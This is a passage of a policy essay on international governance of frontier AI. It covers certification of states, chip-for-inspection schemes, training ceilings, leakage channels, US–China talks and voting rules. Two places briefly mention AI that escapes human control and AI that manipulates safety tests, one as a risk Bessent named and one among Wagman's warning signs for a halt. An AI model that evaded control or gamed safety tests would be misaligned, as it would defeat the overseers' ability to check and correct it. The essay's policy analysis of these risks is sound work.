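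The convention would do little about leakage even if every state joined. It sets no limit on the size of training runs. It exempts national security activities and does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training takes place before a system is available for use. Governments disagreed during the drafting about whether the convention should cover private companies, so they let each party either apply its rules to companies directly or address the risks from companies in some other way.

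### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for reaching non-members comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose jurisdictional certification, in which an international body decides whether a state's own regulation meets a common standard, and trade access depends on the answer. The system would work as follows:

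1. A new International AI Organization sets minimum standards with the help of national regulators.
2. Each state writes them into its own law. It might license AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing to unlicensed AI companies and would have to account for every chip they bought.
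3. The organisation audits the state. It checks both the law and whether the regulator can enforce it, much as FATF does.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

Trager and colleagues borrow much of this from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines but leaves enforcement to national authorities. If the American regulator finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the organisation's minimum standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly to large markets therefore has a reason to comply, whether or not it helped to write the rules.

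Certification could also require a state to enforce the import and export bans. Governments often avoid punishing violators because each hopes another will take on the burden. A state that kept trading with violators would lose its own certificate, so states would enforce the bans by default. But Trager and colleagues warn that this stronger version of the agreement could collapse if a country with a large market left and others followed.

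Poor countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their territory, which would save them the expense of building a specialised regulator. The board would include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society groups. The plan doesn't require members to be democracies, but it allows a small group to start and expand later, partly because the prospect of that group going ahead alone might encourage others to agree.

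#### Gaps in certification

The suggested thresholds date from 2023 and would leave a large gap today. A data centre with just under 1,000 H100s would not need a licence or have to report its customers, but it could train a model at the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

The plan also covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and think military limits would be harder to negotiate. A government could exploit this exemption by moving a frontier project into its defence ministry.

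Import bans would be difficult to enforce too, because it may not be possible to tell from a finished product which model was used to make it. Chip exports are easier to control, so the export half of the plan is probably stronger.

### Advanced chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes enforcing safety standards by restricting chip exports. An International AI Agency would set the standards, check compliance and help countries benefit from AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly makes nuclear supplies conditional on inspection.

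The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. At first it might only compare companies' safety policies with what they did. Later it could monitor chips remotely, and eventually it might send auditors into the largest data centres. The chip agreement would also develop in stages:

- **Registry.** Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer. Belfield thinks a minimal registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
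- **Chain of custody.** If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors inspect random samples.
- **Hardware controls.** A chip might confirm its location, or need a regularly renewed certificate to go on working properly.
- **Conditional sales.** States that do not meet the agency's standards lose access to new chips until they do.

Trager and colleagues would mostly audit governments, whereas Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres directly. The difference is particularly important for China, because an audit of its regulator would reassure other governments only if they believed the regulator would report a secret project that the Communist Party wanted. Inspectors inside the data centres would depend less on the regulator's honesty, but they might learn commercial secrets.

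Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to chip controls and the risk of espionage. But China could regain some access to chips if inspectors could confirm that it was complying, which is more than current export controls offer. Belfield also wants to stop "compute havens", countries that would use weak rules to attract AI companies, as tax havens use low taxes.

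The plan has become harder to carry out since Belfield wrote it in September 2024, because smuggled chips and Huawei's growing output already give China a partial substitute for what the agreement would offer. Belfield had judged that chip smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own supply.

The plan could also create a nuclear-style divide between states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. Belfield expects complaints of unfairness and thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the restrictions. A further proposal, for the United States and its allies to do frontier training in a joint project, would widen the divide.

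### Different members for different jobs

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a single body probably could not do all this. It describes a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no central authority, as the more likely outcome. A broad UN process could assess the science, a smaller group could control exports, and companies could take part alongside governments where their knowledge was needed.

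The paper describes two levels of safety standards. The UN would agree on rules that every country could accept, and democracies such as the G7 would treat these as a minimum, hold themselves to higher standards, and try to spread those standards later. The democracies might also rate countries' AI regulation, as FATF rates financial controls, to discourage companies from investing where the rules were weak.

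According to the paper, minimum obligations set through the UN would probably be weak because governments disagree about surveillance and censorship. China and Russia accepted UNESCO's recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. A narrower text about catastrophic accidents might set stronger obligations, since governments would not have to agree on surveillance or censorship.

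Conditional access could also push countries towards a supplier with looser terms. The paper argues that nuclear controls succeeded partly because countries that wanted reactors had no such supplier, while China may be willing to supply AI without conditions. China and its partners could form a rival group with its own standards. To reduce that risk, the Carnegie Endowment recommends involving developing-world democracies, especially India, in writing the rules.

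A loose group of institutions is easier to start than a new world organisation, because each can begin when its own members are ready. But a state could join the institution that offers technical help and stay out of the one that limits AI training. To prevent this, the institutions would have to enforce each other's conditions, for instance by giving computing power only to states that had also accepted inspectors.

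### Six duties, three possible floors

Whether a two-tier agreement stops leakage depends on which duties go into the universal tier. Suppose an agreement has six duties, and its drafters consider three versions of the floor:

| Duty | Reporting floor | Tracking floor | Ceiling floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Every state | Every state | Every state |
| Report dangerous incidents | Every state | Every state | Every state |
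| Keep a register of advanced chips | Core only | Every state | Every state |
| Admit inspectors | Core only | Every state | Every state |
| Train nothing above a ceiling | Core only | Core only | Every state |
| Share safety research | Core only | Core only | Core only |

If every state accepted its duties and the inspectors were competent, these leakage channels would stay open:

| Leakage channel | Reporting floor | Tracking floor | Ceiling floor |
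|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories outside the core carry on | Open | Open, but inspectors can see them | Closed |
| Companies in the core train abroad | Open | Open, but inspectors can see them | Closed |
| Smugglers supply secret data centres | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Researchers publish better methods | Open | Open | Open |
| Developers publish model weights | Open | Open | Open for models below the ceiling |
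| Competition draws members out | Open | Open | Mostly closed |

A minimum reporting requirement closes none of them. It would still have some value, because governments would know about declared projects and could respond sooner. Reports of accidents might help developers elsewhere avoid the same mistake. But a state could stop reporting just when it had something to hide, and without inspectors others might not notice.

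The minimum tracking requirement would make that kind of deception harder. But it would not stop anyone outside the core from openly training a larger model, so members would know how fast they were falling behind but be unable to prevent it.

Suppose again that ten projects each have an independent 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 9.6 per cent. Five are in the core, four are in China and one is in a Gulf state with large data centres. If states outside the core only have to report, the core's five projects have to stop, but two of them continue through subsidiaries in the Gulf. Seven projects remain, with a total risk of 6.8 per cent. If states outside the core also have to observe the ceiling, and the Gulf state accepts this but China refuses, only China's four projects continue and the total risk is 3.9 per cent.

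In this example, a ceiling leaves less risk than a minimum reporting requirement accepted by every state, even if China rejects the ceiling. Without China, however, the ceiling might last only as long as the democratic core keeps its lead.

#### A ceiling that applies only in an emergency

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group, proposes an option between reporting and a permanent ceiling in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and specified work would slow down or stop once those signs appeared. Possible signs include AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in computing.

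A halt triggered by warning signs could be easier to accept than a permanent limit, because governments would give up nothing until the signs appeared. Wagman argues that the two countries only need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid, and that cheating only needs to be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice. But most of the signs would appear inside laboratories, so the universal tier would still need inspections. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, the first of the signs may already have appeared, and the treaty might require a halt as soon as it took effect.

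### Who would adjust the ceiling?

A ceiling in the universal tier affects states without a vote very unequally. Most have no large data centres and would give up little by accepting it. China would give up its frontier programme, and Gulf states might lose the business of renting out their data centres for frontier training. If the ceiling also bound the core, American companies would bear at least as much of the burden as Chinese ones. If the core could train above it, perhaps in a joint project like Belfield's, most of the burden would fall on excluded states with serious AI ambitions.

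Even a ceiling that applied equally to every state would leave open who could change it. Because algorithms keep improving, the ceiling would have to fall to remain equally strict. If improvements keep cutting the computing required for a given capability to a third each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 4.1 × 10²¹ after five. A state that accepted only the first figure would have agreed to very little.

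This is a legal problem as well as a political one. Under Article 37, if China accepted the ceiling in writing as a third state, the core could not tighten it for China without Chinese consent, unless China had agreed in advance that it could. The core would therefore have no guarantee that the ceiling would keep up with the technology. China would risk losing its right to buy chips at any time, because the core could normally withdraw that right without China's consent.

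The agreement could include a formula that lowers the ceiling each year, based on independent researchers' measurements of how quickly algorithms are improving. That would leave less room for politics, although governments would still argue about the measurements, and the ceiling might not fall fast enough after a sudden breakthrough.

Another option would be to let every state vote on changes to the minimum obligations, while only the core voted on its own deeper commitments. States outside the core would then have a say in the rules that bound them, but no veto over how democracies shared research or chips among themselves. Changes to the minimum obligations could be decided by majority vote, as they are when parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits, so that China could not block every reduction. But giving each state one vote would worry Washington too, because countries with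 no AI industry could outvote those that had one.

### Basing access on conduct

Trager et al. and Belfield would both let a state earn access to advanced chips through its behaviour. The Montreal Protocol made a similar offer to non-parties that could prove they kept to its limits. For AI, a conduct test might require a state to enforce the training ceiling, register its chips and admit inspectors. The test would not depend on the form of government, so a one-party state could pass and a democracy could fail by sheltering an illegal project.

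American chip controls do not specify what China would have to do to have them lifted. A published test for lifting them could make the controls an incentive to accept inspection. It would also fit the verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments that Amodei proposes as a third step.

#### Breaking out with the chips

A state could behave well until it had enough chips and then expel the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 12 days. Belfield argues that a state needs continuing access to chips because they soon become outdated. That is true if its rivals keep buying newer chips, but less reassuring if they have stopped at a ceiling, because old chips may then be enough to overtake them.

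Chips that need a regularly renewed certificate to run would reduce this danger, if their owners could not disable the mechanism. But a buyer would have to trust that nobody would switch the chips off during an unrelated dispute, so China might prefer Huawei's. Renting computing from data centres in the core would be safer for the core, since the provider could end the service at once, but it would leave the customer more dependent.

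#### Who judges, and what counts

A conduct test also needs an impartial judge. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India shows how easily exporting governments can make exceptions for friendly states when they make the decision. An independent audit with public criteria would be better, although governments would probably still have to act on the findings.

Even a fair judge would need a test that served two different purposes, limiting training and preventing repression. If the test covered only training limits and inspection, a government could pass it and then use the chips it received to watch and arrest its opponents. Adding human rights conditions would reduce that risk, but fewer autocracies would qualify and more training could stay outside the agreement. The core might use the narrow test when sharing safety warnings and technical help, and the wider one when supplying chips.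 China would then receive only the benefits that are safest to share, which may not be enough to persuade it to accept a ceiling on training.

The test would have to apply to the United States as well. In principle its allies could penalise it, because American AI companies depend on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, a NATO member, both rely heavily on the United States for their security, so neither would be likely to cut off supplies.

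## Would excluded states accept rules made by others?

A government outside the democratic core would have to decide whether it was better off following the core's rules or refusing them. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and cannot make advanced chips, so they would probably give up little by following the rules. China would give up far more and could hold out longer, which makes it the hardest state to persuade.

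### What kind of deal would leave China second?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that keep it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

A deal could apply the same rule to both countries and still keep China second. If both slow to half speed, the American lead of roughly eight months never closes. A training ceiling set at today's frontier would be better for China, which could go on training until it drew level. That would take between six months and a little over a year, according to the catch-up formula.

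Under a much lower ceiling on training, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China could train anything better than its existing models, and the best of those are American. The strictest agreements are therefore the most likely to keep China in second place, unless the United States also retires some models or shares the use of them. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States would have five to seven times as much computing power to run them on.

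### Would pressure bring China in?

The obvious things to throttle are advanced chips, the machines that make them, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that continuing to race is worth 7 to China, a deal as an equal is worth 6, and a deal that keeps it second is worth 3. China loses 5 from throttling at first, but that loss, and with it the pressure to accept a deal, shrinks as Chinese manufacturers replace the missing supply.

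| Situation | Racing is worth | Deal as an equal (6) | Deal as permanent second (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No throttling | 7 | China refuses | China refuses |
| Throttling, no supply replaced | 2 | China accepts | China accepts |
| Throttling, half replaced | 4.5 | China accepts | China refuses |
| Throttling, nine-tenths replaced | 6.5 | China refuses | China refuses |

In this example, China would have a reason to leave the unequal deal once it had replaced a fifth of the missing supply, but it would stay in the equal one until it had replaced four-fifths. Pressure can therefore sustain an equal deal for much longer than an unequal one.

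China has been working on that replacement, partly by turning down chips that the United States was willing to sell. In September 2025, its internet regulator again told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China three months later, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit sales of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

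Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, and that China was probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an Associated Press report that American controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow. Each side has an interest in its version, but both could be right, since an industry can grow quickly and still be far behind.

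Beijing is still interested in American technology. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, looser chip controls were among his main requests, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Perhaps he wants the chips without coming to depend on them.

Restricting China's access to chips has probably sped up its self-sufficiency already, but it should still give Washington some leverage for as long as Chinese chips are years behind. Whether that leverage can bring China into an agreement depends on what Washington offers with it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the other side believes it will escape the punishment by complying.

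Recent American policy makes it hard to believe either the threat to keep chip export controls or the promise to lift them. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first demanding 20. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the controls depend on American politics and money, and that accepting inspectors would not get them lifted.

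### Rival clubs in 2026

If the core pushes too hard, other countries can now join another group. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated principles include "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). No major Western democracy was among the founders. WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

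The American-led Pax Silica has also grown. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and by August its declaration had 25 signatories, according to a timeline from the think tank ITIF (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. Thirty-five countries, many of them also signatories to the declaration, signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

Pax Silica seems to choose members more for what they can contribute to the supply chain than for how they are governed. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the members, so the group is not a democratic core. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes criticism that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

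#### The letter that told countries to choose

In August, reporters learned that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated and unsent when ChinaTechNews.com described it, and it did not mention China or WAICO. It is evidence of what some American officials wanted to say, but only weak evidence of American policy.

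Countries can belong to both groups, and many governments seem to prefer that. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers were joining every group instead of choosing sides. A democratic core that demanded exclusive loyalty would probably lose some of the countries it wanted. It might do better to ask members of both groups to accept the same minimum obligations.

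#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and planned five working groups. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, were expected to sign soon afterwards. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

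China's foreign ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity, and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. That objection would be stronger against a democracies-only regime than against a group that includes two Gulf monarchies.

The growth of Pax Silica and WAICO shows that governments readily join a group that offers them investment or technology and asks for little in return. Neither group limits the training of frontier AI models, so their growth does not show that states would accept such a limit. ChinaTechNews.com reports that China has promised 5,000 AI training places to developing countries, a number that comes from Chinese state media. A core that asked the same countries to admit inspectors would have to offer considerably more.

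### What the United States and China agreed

AI was on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. Bessent had named two risks for the leaders to discuss, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control, according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column in Townhall. Campbell (2026) wrote *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* before the leaders' next meeting, in September, and thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two might cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

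Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI, although the Biden administration had held one in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a warning system for AI incidents that affect national security. On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

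On the same day, Trump ruled out working with Beijing on AI, telling reporters that he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was far ahead (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). After meeting the heads of American AI companies on 29 September, he rejected both a slowdown and safety cooperation with China (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, 2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Prescott (*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, 2026) wrote that the summit might come to look like "a fatal blunder".

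The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention that agreement. On the same visit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

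### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
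- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but China, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to the G20 and would help write the compact. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to global rules could block the compact as easily as a Chinese objection could. Countries outside the G20, such as Pakistan, would again be given rules made by others, except where the EU or the African Union represented them.

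The compact's aims are closest to the reporting floor of a two-tier agreement, with outside checks added. They do not include a training limit. Letting independent experts into its laboratories would be a much larger concession for China than anything it has signed so far.

### Signed, announced and merely said

Only three of this year's main events produced a text that governments signed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
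|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Statement on AI opportunity | Signed text, 35 countries |
| 16 July | Founding of WAICO | Signed agreement, 29 countries |
| August | American letter against "duplicative initiatives" | Unsent draft |
| 26 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | Announcement by both governments |
| Late September | Refusal to work with China on AI safety | Statements by Trump |
| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration | Signed text without treaty duties, ten countries |
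| 19 November | Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent's account of a meeting |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | British proposal |

The American and Chinese governments have not signed any of these texts together, but their narrow agreements have survived a good deal of hostility. The Shenzhen meeting took place three days after the new chip restrictions, and Bessent said competition over AI would not affect what the two leaders had agreed. There was also a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recalls.

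However, neither side gives up much under these commitments. Neither military wants software to start a war by itself, and an incident channel does not require anyone to stop training or admit inspectors, whereas a ceiling would require both.

Nobody has yet tested whether China would accept rules made by democracies, because the United States, the most important democracy, refuses to make them. While Trump rejects coordination, Xi can praise it without having to commit to anything. Xi's statements suggest that China would join a negotiation, but they are little evidence of what it would sign.

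### When a profitable deal still looks unfair

Governments sometimes refuse terms that would leave them better off. People do the same in an experiment called the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Players reject offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. These players are students dividing small sums, but governments also have a reason to refuse humiliating terms, because their publics and rivals notice when they accept them.

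The Townhall columnist told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up to nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one remark, but it suggests that some people in Beijing see safety agreements as a way of gradually losing to the United States.

Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, mainly wants access to the technology. Its foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China, by contrast, might accept a rule that bound the United States equally. Neither demand is strictly about voting, but the core would have to keep changing the ceiling as algorithms improved, so a state that accepted today's terms without a vote would be trusting the core to set all later terms.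 The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered most states an unequal bargain, but its central promise stayed the same.

### Four ways to give rule-takers a say

A core of only democracies can pass rules that autocracies oppose and block rules that democracies oppose. It could share decisions with other states without losing both powers. Democracies that mainly fear bad rules could manage with only the power to block, but those that want to tighten the ceiling quickly also need the power to pass rules over autocracies' objections.

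#### Seats for major developers

The regime could reserve council seats for the states with the most advanced AI, whatever their form of government. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute similarly gives seats on its board to the members most advanced in nuclear technology.

How much the core would lose by admitting China depends on the voting rule. China could block any new rule if the council decided by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under majority voting, it would have a voice but could still lose, as it did in the nuclear agency's September vote on Iran.

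In either case, democracies would give up their private discussions. Chinese officials would see early drafts and hear which weaknesses worried American inspectors. The council would no longer consist only of democracies, but they could still control it while they held most of the seats. They might lose that majority if seats depended on computing power and Gulf states kept building data centres.

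#### Separate majorities

A new rule could need a majority of democracies and a majority of all other states, much as the Montreal Protocol requires majorities of both developed and developing countries. Democracies could still block a rule but could no longer pass one alone.

China could not block a rule alone either. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, so if all of them voted, 46 would have to oppose a rule to block it. Even if all 38 WAICO members were autocracies and voted with China, they would be eight votes short.

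A power to block is good protection in most treaties, but it is weaker for a training ceiling, because a ceiling that nobody lowers becomes looser each year as algorithms improve. States that wanted looser limits would only have to block decisions to lower it. An automatic formula for lowering the ceiling would solve part of this problem, since those states would then need a majority in both groups to stop it.

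Sorting states into democracies and others would also cause disputes. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, and India would object to being put in that voting group. The regime could instead sort states by computing power, as the Montreal Protocol sorted them by consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, but then the United States and China would be in the same group and there would be no democratic core.

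#### A vote only on the minimum obligations

If every state voted on the minimum obligations and only the core voted on its deeper commitments, the core itself would remain fully democratic.

How much the core's members would give up depends on what the universal tier covers. If it covered only reporting, they would lose little, but excluded states would also gain little. If it included the training ceiling, the core would hand over the regime's most important rule and keep exclusive control only of matters that affect catastrophic risk less. Small states might then vote to raise the ceiling, hoping to attract data centres.

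One safeguard would be to let a majority of all states tighten the minimum obligations, but to require both that majority and the core's consent to loosen them. Democracies would then keep a veto over the changes they fear most. Excluded states would have real influence, though China would notice that only the core had a veto.

#### A fixed path to full membership

The core could publish conditions for full membership and promise a vote to any state that met them. If the conditions included free elections, China would not qualify under its present government. The core would stay democratic, but the promise would offer China nothing. If the conditions covered only conduct, such as three years of successful inspections, China could qualify, but the core would then include an autocracy.

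A promise of future membership means little to an excluded state if existing members can keep changing the requirements. Turkey applied to join what is now the EU in 1987, began membership talks in 2005, and is still not a member. The regime could avoid this by automatically admitting any state that met the requirements, unless most members voted that it had broken the rules. Democracies would then give up the right to refuse a state simply because they distrusted it.

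A three-year wait would also leave China without a vote while the core made some of its largest changes to the ceiling. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it will fall 27-fold in that time. A shorter wait would be fairer to China, but it would give inspectors less time to learn whether China was hiding anything.
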